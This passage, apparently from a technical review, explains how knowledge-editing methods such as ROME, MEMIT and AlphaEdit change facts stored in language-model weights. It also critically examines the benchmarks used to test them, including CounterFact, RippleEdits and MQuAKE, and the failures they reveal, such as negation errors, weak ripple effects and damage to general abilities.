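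3 · (1, −0.96) = (3, −2.88)

The output for k1 still rises by exactly 3, but the output for k2 falls by about 0.50 and the output for the third key rises by about 0.67. No other update that raises the output for k1 by 3 has a smaller total squared error on the old keys. Moving the row along k1, as gradient descent does, would have raised the two old outputs by 1.8 and 2.4. ROME reduces the total squared error from 9 to about 0.71, but it can't reach zero, because the two old keys span both dimensions of the row and any change to the row therefore changes the output for at least one of them.

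Meng and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-J with 2,000 edits from CounterFact, each made separately. The scores are percentages, and they compare the probabilities of the old and new answers, as in the fine-tuning tests above:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
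| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

ROME was the only method that scored well on all three measures. MEND was at some disadvantage because it was trained on Wikipedia passages instead of facts of this kind. But on GPT-2 XL, a version of MEND trained on CounterFact generalized to 97.0 percent of paraphrases while its locality fell to 5.5 percent. Locality probably fell because MEND's training draws its unrelated inputs at random, and these are rarely about similar subjects.

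The generated texts showed the same difference. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model edited with MEND then also placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in medicine, while the model edited with ROME still placed him in astronomy, as the unedited model had wrongly done. Meng and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to compare texts written after 50 edits. The volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as the one from limited fine-tuning when judging which was more consistent with the new fact, but they found ROME's texts somewhat less fluent.

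### MEMIT: thousands of edits at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to insert thousands together. In place of ROME's exact constraint, MEMIT minimizes the total squared error on old and new facts:

‖ŴK₀ − V₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − V₁‖²

K₀ and V₀ hold the old keys and values, and K₁ and V₁ hold the new ones. By the same steps as before, without the constraint, the best change is

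Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where R = V₁ − WK₁ holds the current errors on the new facts. C₀ stands for K₀K₀ᵀ, and the researchers estimate it as λ times the average of kkᵀ over sample text. Unlike in ROME, this scale matters, because it sets the weight of the old facts against the new. A typical λ is 15,000, which amounts to treating the layer as if it stored 15,000 typical keys.

In the three-key example, giving the old keys more weight reduces the side effects but also weakens the edit. If k2 and the third key are treated as old keys with a weight of 1 each, the output for k1 rises by 2.78 instead of 3, and the side effects shrink slightly, to −0.47 and +0.62. With a weight of 10 each, the side effects shrink to −0.28 and +0.38, but the output for k1 rises by only 1.68.

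MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers to keep the change in each one small. In GPT-J it uses layers 3 to 8, a range chosen using causal tracing. For each fact, the editor first finds a target vector that would make the model give the new answer if it replaced the residual stream vector at the subject's last token after layer 8. The editor then changes W_proj in layer 3 to supply one sixth of the difference between the target and the current vector. This alters the inputs to all later layers, so the editor runs the model again before changing layer 4 to supply one fifth of the remaining difference. This continues up to layer 8, which supplies the rest.

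Meng and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-J with 10,000 edits from CounterFact in the same model:

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

MEND scored high on locality because it hardly changed the model. ROME's scores of about 50 mean complete failure, since a model that assigned probabilities at random would score about the same on each of these comparisons. Fine-tuning scored well on reliability, but the resulting model could no longer write normal text.

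MEMIT did nearly as well on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, with scores of 97.2, 82.2 and 70.8 percent. In a stricter test with 10,000 true facts, the correct answer had to be the model's most probable one. MEMIT raised GPT-J's accuracy on the edited questions from 26.4 to 96.7 percent, and accuracy on paraphrases reached 89.7 percent. In small batches, ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases better than MEMIT's, which the researchers attribute to ROME's exact constraint. The 10,000 counterfactual edits took MEMIT about 7.4 hours, compared with 29 minutes for fine-tuning, although the program computed the target vectors one by one when it could have computed them in parallel.

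### AlphaEdit: staying out of the directions in use

MEMIT always trades some accuracy on old facts for accuracy on new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to avoid the trade by allowing changes only in directions that the old keys do not use. If a change Δ satisfies ΔK₀ = 0, then

(W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀

and the matrix produces the same outputs as before for every key in K₀. Such changes make up what Fang and colleagues call the null space of K₀.

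To find these directions, the editor collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, a set of perpendicular directions. The eigenvalue of each direction measures how strongly the keys use it, and an eigenvalue of zero means that every key is perpendicular to it. Putting the unused directions side by side as the columns of a matrix U gives the projection

P = UUᵀ

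Multiplying any change by P removes the part that would affect the old keys. AlphaEdit then looks for the Δ that minimizes

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

The first term measures the error on the new facts, and the second keeps the change small. The third protects facts from earlier rounds of editing, whose keys form K_p. The solution closely resembles that of MEMIT:

| Method | Change to the matrix in a sequence of edits |
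|---|---|
| MEMIT | R K₁ᵀ (K_pK_pᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹ |
| AlphaEdit | R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹ |

I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. P depends only on the old keys, so an editor needs to compute it only once for each matrix.

In the two-key example, the only direction k2 does not use is (0.8, −0.6). If we ignore the penalty on size, AlphaEdit moves the row 3.75 units in that direction, which gives (3, −2.25), the same update as ROME. When we add the third key, the eigenvalues for it and k2 together are 1.96 and 0.04, so no unused direction remains. P is therefore zero, and AlphaEdit could not edit the row at all.

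Real models should have the same problem. Keys in the models that Fang and colleagues tested have between 6,400 and about 16,400 entries, and 100,000 varied keys would normally use every direction at least a little. Fang and colleagues say in a footnote that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so they treat any eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero. Raising that cutoff to 0.05 would make an edit possible in the three-key example. The permitted direction would be (1, −1), and the update (3, −3) would change the output for k2 by −0.6 and the output for the third key by +0.6. AlphaEdit's proof that old outputs stay unchanged therefore holds for an exact null space, but the program uses an approximate one.

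The reported scores fit this reading. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits from CounterFact in successive batches of 100. On LLaMA3, a model with 8 billion weights, AlphaEdit reached 98.9 percent reliability and 94.2 percent generalization, compared with 65.7 and 64.7 percent for MEMIT. On GPT-J the two methods were almost equal on these measures, but AlphaEdit had better locality, at 75.5 percent compared with 63.6 percent. On LLaMA3, locality fell from 89.5 percent before the edits to 67.9 percent with AlphaEdit and 51.6 percent with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's drop of more than 20 points suggests that its edits changed other knowledge. Besides the approximation, a probable cause is that the 100,000 keys AlphaEdit protects did not include all the keys of the neighboring subjects in the test.

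### What newer editors change

Recent editors mostly modify parts of these methods. Among learned editors, *HiEdit* (2026) transforms the rank-one factors of the gradient, as MEND does, and adds reinforcement learning for models that need edits over a long period. *PropMEND* (2025) changes the losses used to train MEND's networks, aiming to make new facts carry over to related questions.

For methods that calculate the change, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write a single objective that covers ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit:

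λ₁‖(W₀ + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ₂‖(W₀ + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

Editing a weight matrix creates a conflict between new keys, whose outputs should change, and old keys, whose outputs should stay the same. MEMIT gives the error on each a finite weight, λ₁ for the new keys and λ₂ for the old. If λ₁ grows without limit, the new facts must hold exactly, as in ROME. If λ₂ grows without limit, the old outputs cannot change, as in AlphaEdit.

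Much recent work concerns edits made one after another, because models tend to collapse after many of them. ROME and the original MEMIT calculate each edit as if there had been no earlier ones, so a new edit can disturb facts inserted earlier. According to Liu and colleagues, the best sequential editors now include the keys of earlier edits among those they protect, as AlphaEdit does with K_p. Other methods calculate a change with an existing method and then trim it, for instance by setting its smallest entries to zero or removing the part that falls in directions important to the original model. *LOKI* (2026) also restricts changes to a null space, but it needs no stored memory of earlier edits and adds no weights to the model.

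Liu and colleagues propose an update that gives the same matrix after every edit as solving for all the edits so far at once. In slightly simplified form, with k and v as the key and value of the new fact, it is

W_new = W + λ₁(v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹

A starts as λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ and grows by λ₁kkᵀ with each edit, including the current one, so an editor has to store only A, however many edits there have been. Liu and colleagues also derive upper limits on the size of the weights. The limit grows linearly with the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits and logarithmically for methods that protect earlier keys, but it stays constant for the new update. The equivalence applies to a single matrix with given keys and values, and rounding errors can build up over a long sequence of edits. In a full model, each edit can also change the keys and target values that the editor computes for the next fact.

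How well an edit works can depend as much on the model's design as on the editing formula. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) closely reproduced AlphaEdit's reliability, generalization and locality scores after 2,000 edits on its original three models. The method also worked on Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8 percent reliability on CounterFact, but reliability was only 45.3 percent on Gemma2-2B and 48.9 percent on Phi-3. The Phi-3 result is hard to interpret because that model's scores were nearly random even before the edits. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that AlphaEdit does poorly on Gemma 2 because the model rescales the MLP's output by its overall size before adding it to the residual stream. AlphaEdit assumes the output is added directly, so the model may receive a different change from the one the method calculated.

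## Does an edited model act on the new fact?

Editing a model can make it answer "Rome" when someone asks where the Eiffel Tower is. Whether the model then acts as if the tower were in Rome depends on which of its other answers change. It is not obvious which ones should, because the triple (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome) would be true if Eiffel's company had built the tower in Rome or if someone had moved it there from Paris.

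### What a rational believer would conclude

The dominant theory of rational belief change comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and philosophers call it AGM after them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, AGM represents what someone believes as a set of sentences, K, that includes all of its own logical consequences. There are three ways to change the set:

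- Expansion, K + p, adds a sentence p and everything that now follows, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that p no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

Editing a fact corresponds to revision, which combines the other two operations:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here ¬p is the negation of p. The believer first gives up the belief that p is false, and then adds p.

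The first step causes the difficulty. Let p be "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and suppose someone believes that the tower was built in Paris, that it has not moved since, and that nothing in Paris is also in Rome. Together these beliefs imply that p is false, so accepting p requires giving up at least one of them, and logic alone does not determine which.

| Belief given up | What happened | Could visitors to the Paris World's Fair of 1889 climb the tower? | Where is the tower now? |
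|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has moved the tower | Someone moved it to Rome | Yes | Italy |
| Builders put it up in Paris | They built it in Rome | No | Italy |
| Nothing in Paris is also in Rome | The two cities overlap | Yes | Unclear |

AGM therefore needs another input, such as a ranking of beliefs by how much they explain and how useful they are. Any sensible ranking rules out overlapping cities, but people could reasonably disagree about the other two options. A triple doesn't include a ranking, so after this edit a test question about the World's Fair has no clear answer, though one about the country does.

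*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve open problems of this kind. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else. If it learns that the moon is made of cheese, nobody can work out the consequences for the Apollo missions, although developers might want to test edits on such deeply held beliefs. An edit also comes without a source or evidence, which a person would use to decide how far to trust a claim. AGM's Success postulate requires the believer to accept every new sentence, and it is controversial because some claims are too implausible to accept. Developers want a model to accept their own edits, but probably not every claim a user makes in a chat.

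Other problems on the list concern the model. A language model learns from text by many people and may imitate different authors in different contexts, so it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. It is also unclear whether ordinary training teaches a model to revise its beliefs, since the training data don't change in response to new information. A few steps of gradient descent toward a new answer may therefore have little in common with rational revision. As one piece of evidence on the other side, Hase and colleagues mention that during fine-tuning, models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative.

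### An edited model and an ideal reasoner

AGM treats belief as all or nothing. Hase and colleagues instead use Bayesian theories, which assign probabilities to beliefs, as their standard. They invented a world, trained a small model on it, and calculated exactly what probabilities the model should assign after an edit.

They started from Wikidata and made some facts depend on others. A person's place of education, for example, affects their likely occupation. They wrote 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world, and trained a transformer with 83 million weights until it had memorized over 90 percent of 100,000 facts. The ideal reasoner estimates probabilities by counting sentences. To predict an occupation, it averages over the places where the person may have studied:

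P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) · P(school)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edit raises a model's probability that someone attended a new university to 0.95, leaving 0.05 for the old one. If 60 percent of the new university's graduates are politicians, compared with 5 percent of the old one's, the model's probability that this person is a politician should become 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.57.

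The researchers edited the model with a form of fine-tuning that limits the weight change to a column vector times a row vector, as in ROME. One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university to San Salvador University. In the invented world, this should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make this change.

Across 5,000 test cases, the model gave the requested new answer every time, and its answers about other people hardly changed. But when the edit should also have changed a second fact about the same person, the model matched the ideal reasoner's new answer only 1 percent of the time. Its average error in probability on those second facts rose from 0.34 to 0.59. After the edit to Coates's education, the model did not accept the sentence stating the new fact when it was followed by "is true".

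The last failure is weak evidence about editing, because the model had not learned what "true", "and" or "not" mean. Hase and colleagues also note that a larger model might do better. The 1 percent result is stronger evidence, but it may reflect how the model stored its knowledge. If the model had memorized each person's occupation separately, changing the school would leave the occupation as it was. The model would then resemble the model-free agent in the corridor, which stored the value of each state but not the facts behind it.

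### Ripple effects

Most tests use pretrained models and consequences that are certain. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a set of 5,000 edits called RippleEdits. Each edit comes with questions about facts at most two steps away from it. One of their examples gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

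| Criterion | What the question is about | Correct result after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings | Now include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings | Now include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | Now include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | Now include Carminowe |
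| Preservation | Prince's other siblings | Still include Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother | Unchanged |

The edits come from three groups of Wikidata facts: recent additions, facts about randomly chosen subjects, and facts about subjects with very popular Wikipedia pages. For the last two groups, the researchers replaced the true object with another of the same type, so the capital of France might become London. They then wrote templates and logical rules for each relation, which a program used to generate the questions.

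Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the chosen fact but did poorly on most of the six criteria. Larger models handled ripple effects better, and edits to frequently mentioned subjects led to more logical errors. Putting the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, scored best but still left much room for improvement.

Average scores on RippleEdits can mislead because they include only edits that succeeded in the first place. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used 100 of the edits, and between 18 and 99 of them succeeded, depending on the condition. A method that fails on most edits could therefore score well on the few that remain.

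Zhong and colleagues built another benchmark, MQuAKE (2023), for questions that take several steps of reasoning. After the Eiffel Tower edit, one such question might be "Who heads the government of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" To answer correctly, the model has to get from the tower to Rome, from Rome to Italy, and from Italy to its prime minister. Hase and colleagues cite both benchmarks as evidence that edits generalize poorly to related facts. One likely reason is that the model has also learned "France" as an attribute of the tower. Editing the city doesn't change that attribute, so the model can answer without using "Rome".

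Whether a consequence follows along with an edit may depend on the same overlap that causes interference. Let g₁ be the gradient of the log probability of the new fact, and g₂ the gradient for a related fact. A small step of size η along g₁ changes the log probability of the related fact by about

η (g₁ · g₂)

If the gradients for the edited fact and a related fact are perpendicular, the related fact stays the same even when it logically should change. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) investigates whether gradient similarity predicts ripple effects after edits with ROME and MEMIT. If it does, an edit that avoids overlap with everything else the model knows protects other facts but also tends to block the consequences of the new one.

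### Facts that work in one direction

Some failures involve no fact beyond the new one. A model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" often cannot answer "Who is A's son?" Berglund and colleagues (2024) called this the reversal curse. ROME's edits also work in only one direction.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested whether the problem lies in the model's ability to reason or in how it learned the fact. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, the same information through fine-tuning in one condition and in the prompt in the other.

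The first dataset, from Berglund and colleagues, describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description in training. The test gave the description and asked the model to choose among four names. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, though guessing would be right 25% of the time. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had come after a description in training. So the model can reverse a statement in its prompt, but not one it learned through fine-tuning.

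The researchers then used nonsense words so that the model could not rely on what it already knew. On simple comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", putting the data in the prompt still beat fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. The gap was large for syllogisms, in which the model has to combine two statements.

A fourth dataset used a disguised version of a realistic hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects. On this dataset, fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts in the data helped. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles can also use the fact that eagles have wings to infer that eagles are birds. The reversal curse is therefore weaker for facts learned alongside many related ones, whereas a typical edit supplies one isolated sentence.

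### When the test supplies part of the answer

Papers on model editing report success rates above 90 percent, partly because of how researchers score the answers. Many use teacher forcing, a technique that comes from training. Suppose the right answer to "Who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene?" is "John Russell Hind". Under teacher forcing, the test program has the model predict the first token, then supplies "John" and has it predict the next, then supplies "John Russell" and has it predict the last. A model that would have begun with "Aubert" can still get credit for completing the name. The test also stops at the last token of the right answer, so anything the model would have written next doesn't affect the score.

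Yang and colleagues (2025) drew attention to this problem in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model after 1,000 edits. They compared AlphaEdit with RLEdit, which uses reinforcement learning to train an editor, and UltraEdit, which needs no training.

They also gave the models a multiple-choice test, in which the old and new answers appear side by side. In the table, the first two columns give the percentage score on the edited questions, and the third gives the share of cases in which the model chose the new answer:

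| Editor | With teacher forcing | Without teacher forcing | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 37.3 |

Without teacher forcing, the scores fall by 18 to 31 points. The unedited model loses 28 points too, so teacher forcing inflates all scores, not only those of edited models. AlphaEdit still raises the score by 60 points without teacher forcing.

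Gu and colleagues use the term "surface compliance" for a model that writes the new answer but does not choose it over the old one. After edits with RLEdit, for example, the new answer was on average about 3,500 times as probable as the old one when the model answered freely, yet the model chose it in only 42 percent of the multiple-choice questions. When the options included "uncertain", the models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit chose that option far more often than the unedited model did.

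Gu and colleagues describe surface compliance as pervasive, but AlphaEdit did about as well on multiple choice as in free answers. Their results therefore show that some editors produce surface compliance, and that the usual scores do not reveal which ones. Similar scores in the two formats do not establish a deep change either, because *Believe It or Not* found that AlphaEdit failed to implant beliefs deeply.

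AlphaEdit's edits were also easy to override. When the prompt contained a passage supporting the old answer, the edited model chose the new one only 5.9 percent of the time. Following such a passage can be reasonable, and the unedited model did so too, but it still chose the new answer 14.0 percent of the time. The edit had therefore made the model more responsive to evidence for the old answer.

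In another experiment, Gu and colleagues edited the same 1,000 facts three times, first to the new answers, then to false ones, then back to the new answers. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the current round's target 79.4 percent of the time after the first round, 56.6 percent after the second and 56.8 percent after the third. Repeating the first edit did not restore its full effect, whereas writing an earlier value back into a database row restores the row completely.

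### The new answer after "is not"

Liu, Xu and colleagues used a simpler test in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025). They edited models to say that the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English, then prompted the models with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had learned the new fact should not continue with "English".

They also reversed the edit, training the model on the statement that her mother language is *not* English, which gives four combinations of training and test. The table gives the percentage of cases in which an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model produced the target answer ("English" in this example) after editing with each of nine methods. The facts come from a version of CounterFact, and each method made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. Scores should be high in the first and third columns and low in the second and fourth.

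| Method | Trained on "is", tested on "is" | Trained on "is", tested on "is not" | Trained on "is not", tested on "is not" | Trained on "is not", tested on "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEdit | 97.4 | 76.3 | 97.3 | 86.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 73.1 | 96.0 | 83.0 |
| EMMET | 97.0 | 76.7 | 96.9 | 84.6 |
| MEMIT | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| NAMET | 98.4 | 70.2 | 97.8 | 81.4 |
| PMET | 97.0 | 76.0 | 97.0 | 86.4 |
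| PRUNE | 97.8 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.6 |
| RECT | 98.4 | 69.2 | 97.8 | 81.0 |
| MEMIT-LTI | 97.7 | 66.9 | 97.0 | 75.6 |

The last column shows the most serious failure. Neither the old knowledge nor the edit gives the model a reason to say that Darrieux's mother language is English, yet at least three quarters of such edits produced the target answer.

The design of these methods helps explain why. They act at the end of the subject's name, here "Darrieux", so the edit adds the same content whether the sentence continues with "is" or "is not". Later layers could in principle combine that content with the negation. But the methods choose the content only to make "English" more probable after one prompt, and the easiest way to do that may be to make it more probable whenever Darrieux comes up.

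Liu and colleagues make a broader argument by comparing editing with adversarial attacks. An attacker can add faint noise to a picture of a panda so that a classifier labels it a gibbon, though people still see a panda. Such attacks work because networks contain shortcuts, which are small changes that alter the output without changing anything meaningful. An editing method also looks for a small change that produces a chosen output, but in the weights instead of the input. A shortcut meets that goal as well as a change in what the model understands, and tests that check only for the new answer cannot distinguish the two. They conclude that precise editing conflicts with a full understanding of the new fact.

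They also tested whether the models would accept the new fact as a statement. They asked, for instance, whether it is true or false that Darrieux's mother tongue is English. The following table gives the range over the nine methods on Llama 3, again in percent:

| Dataset | Trained on "is", tested on "is" | Trained on "is", tested on "is not" | Trained on "is not", tested on "is" | New fact judged true |
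|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6–98.4 | 66.9–76.7 | 75.6–86.4 | 46.1–76.5 |
| ZsRE | 93.6–96.4 | 83.0–88.6 | 81.9–91.9 | 60.0–70.9 |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7 | 52.4–64.9 | 67.3–81.8 | 16.3–34.2 |
| WikiCounterfact | 65.1–78.3 | 4.2–8.2 | 34.2–55.8 | 45.8–65.8 |

AlphaEdit scored highest on the true-or-false questions for CounterFact, with 76.5 percent, compared with 64.6 for MEMIT and 46.1 for EMMET. Results were much worse on Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, where the nine methods scored between 27.0 percent (EMMET) and 37.3 percent (MEMIT) on CounterFact, and AlphaEdit scored 31.2.

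These numbers do not support the claim that all nine methods "collapse entirely" under negation on every dataset. On WikiCounterfact, models trained on "is" gave the new answer after "is not" in only 4 to 8 percent of cases. Liu and colleagues also do not report how the unedited models completed the "is not" prompts. An unedited model that gives French as Darrieux's mother language could correctly say that her mother language is not English. The second column may therefore partly reflect how the model ordinarily handles negation.

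In the true-or-false test, Liu and colleagues left out statements that the model judged true both before and after the edit, so an edit that changed nothing would score zero. A score of 60 or 70 percent therefore reflects a substantial change in the model's judgments. But the test contained no false statements, so a damaged model that always answered "true" would get a perfect score. EMMET's results on Qwen2.5 look like an example of this problem. The edited model scored 74.1 percent on the MQuAKE facts but produced the new answer directly in only 38.2 percent of cases.

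The experiments show that many edits tie an answer to a name, largely regardless of the words between them. This may be avoidable. An editor could include negated prompts in the search and penalize the new answer there, but Liu and colleagues did not try this.

### Training on the consequences

If a model does not infer the consequences of an edit, a developer can add them to the edit. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses chains of logical rules to find other facts that should change with the edited one. In the Prince example, the rule that siblinghood is symmetric leads to a second edit, to Carminowe's siblings. This approach suits relations with strict rules, but it helps less with Coates's occupation, which is likely but not certain given her university.

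Lampinen and colleagues used the model itself to work out the consequences of its training data. They put the data in the prompt, where the model reasons well, and asked it to write rephrasings, reversals and inferences that connect several documents. They then fine-tuned the model on the original data plus these additions. On the celebrity reversals, accuracy rose from near zero to about the level the model reached with the data in its prompt. Results also improved on the nonsense comparisons, the syllogisms and the hierarchy, and in many cases the fine-tuned model did better than the prompted one. However, questions about a category in the hierarchy remained hard when training had included only one fact about it.

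This is the best evidence that richer training data can make a new fact usable, but it has two limits. First, the added data probably included many of the reversals used in the test, so the model may still be unable to reverse a fact stored in its weights. That may not matter in practice if the developer can generate every consequence that will come up, but nobody can list every consequence of moving the Eiffel Tower to another country. Second, the facts were invented, so they didn't conflict with anything the model had already learned, whereas an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location has to compete with everything the model has learned about Paris.

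A triple doesn't specify whether someone moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome or Eiffel's company built it there, and no editing formula can supply that detail. A few paragraphs of text can, so a model trained on them would at least have a definite story to learn.

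## What else does an edit change or damage?

An edit changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, including prompts about arithmetic or code that have nothing to do with the edited fact. The usual locality tests cover only other facts, so an edited model can pass them even if it has become worse at writing or reasoning. In 2024, several research groups began looking for this kind of damage.

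Yang, Sun and colleagues reported in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* that a few edits can make a language model collapse, so that it no longer writes coherent text. With ROME, a single edit was sometimes enough. According to Ren and colleagues, a later study by the same group linked such collapses to extremely large weight changes. Gu, Xu and colleagues found more gradual damage in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*. According to *KLOD* (2026), they found that editing can harm reasoning, question answering and the ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Gu, Xu and colleagues also linked the damage to the size of the weight change, and their remedy, RECT, limits it.

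### Edits that distort a ring

Size alone does not explain why changing one fact disturbs others. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this in a two-layer transformer trained on an invented world. They placed all 2,048 of the world's entities on each of three rings, in a different random order each time. Each ring had eight relations, one for each neighbor up to four places away in either direction. The training text consisted of random walks from entity to entity.

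The trained model's activations formed the same rings. When the researchers projected activations of a real model, Llama-3.1-405B, onto two dimensions, the days of the week and the months also each formed a circle. This arrangement helps a model infer facts it has never seen, because an entity's place on the ring determines all its neighbors.

Nishi and colleagues then edited single facts with ROME. The edits distorted the activations for many entities besides the edited one, and in some cases the ring disappeared. The distortion, which the researchers call "representation shattering", was worse when the new answer was farther from the old one along the ring. The edited models also became worse at recalling other facts and at combining them.

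The days of the week show why distance could matter. Suppose a model finds the next day by moving a seventh of the way around a circle, and an editor wants it to answer "Friday" for the day after Monday. One solution is to move Monday to Thursday's place, just before Friday. But then the day before Monday also becomes Wednesday, and two days after Monday becomes Saturday. If the editor had wanted "Wednesday" instead, Monday would have to move only one place rather than three.

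Part of this damage comes from the requested edit, because Friday can't come right after Monday in a seven-day cycle unless other parts of the order change too. However, Nishi and colleagues also saw distortion when they corrected facts that the model had learned wrongly, even though a consistent arrangement exists in that case. They found similar effects for the days of the week in pretrained Llama and Mamba models, and in preliminary tests with countries and their cities. It is less clear how much this explains the damage from editing facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location, which may not belong to such a rigid structure.

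### Small changes and weak signals

Ren and colleagues propose an explanation that does not require facts to form a shape. They start from a layer's outputs for n different inputs, with the average subtracted. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds a set of perpendicular directions and a singular value σ for each, which measures how much the outputs vary in that direction. (This σ is a number, unlike the nonlinear function σ in the MLP.) The typical size of the signal in a direction is σ/√n. If an edit changes the output by c in that direction, the change relative to the usual signal is

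R = |c| / (σ/√n) = √n · |c| / σ

When R is 0.01, the change is 1 percent of the usual signal. When R is above 1, the change is larger than the signal.

Ren and colleagues measured the singular values of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 100,000 inputs, so √n is about 316. The table uses their values for layer 5 and assumes that an edit changes the output by 0.001 in each direction:

| Direction | σ | Usual signal, σ/√n | R |
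|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 194.1 | 0.61 | 0.0016 |
| Weakest | 0.00000338 | 0.00000001 | about 94,000 |

The same change is negligible in the strongest direction and enormous in the weakest, relative to what is normally there. The paper's theorem states only that, for changes of equal size, R is larger where σ is smaller. R also grows with the number of edits. In the worst case, T edits all push the output the same way and R grows T-fold. If the edits pushed in random directions, the changes would partly cancel and R would grow by a factor of roughly √T, so 100 edits would multiply it by about 10 instead of 100.

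One of the theory's three assumptions is "dimensional collapse", meaning that the outputs vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. The measured singular values support this for the weakest directions, but the term overstates the effect. In layers 5 to 25, the effective number of directions in use was 76 to 80 percent of the total. It fell to 25 percent only in layer 31, one of the last.

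Another assumption is that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation to work. The third is that the directions stay in place during editing, which holds only briefly. Ren and colleagues compared the ten strongest directions in layer 30 before and after editing, on a scale where 1 means perfect alignment. With ROME, the alignment was 0.97 after 10 edits, 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50. With AlphaEdit, it was still 0.96 after all the edits in the dataset, although the weaker directions had shifted much more.

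The theorem does not show that edits put much of their change into weak directions, that these directions carry anything meaningful, or that a large R makes answers worse. Ren and colleagues acknowledge all of this and call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis. In the example above, a change of 0.001 in the weakest direction is tiny compared with the signal of 0.61 in the strongest. If the weak direction does not affect later layers, the change does no harm.

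Their own measurements suggest that a large R is often harmless. After one AlphaEdit edit to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, R was above 1 in 4,095 of 4,096 directions in every layer they list from 5 to 30. Yet after 100 such edits, the model's average score on five mathematics tests had fallen only from 53.5 to 53.1 percent.

The measurements may also be unreliable. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single edit changed the output by 1.79 on average, whether the researchers used AlphaEdit, MEMIT or ROME. The standard deviation and maximum were also the same for all three methods. These methods compute different weight changes, so much of the measured change in output probably comes from something other than the edits.

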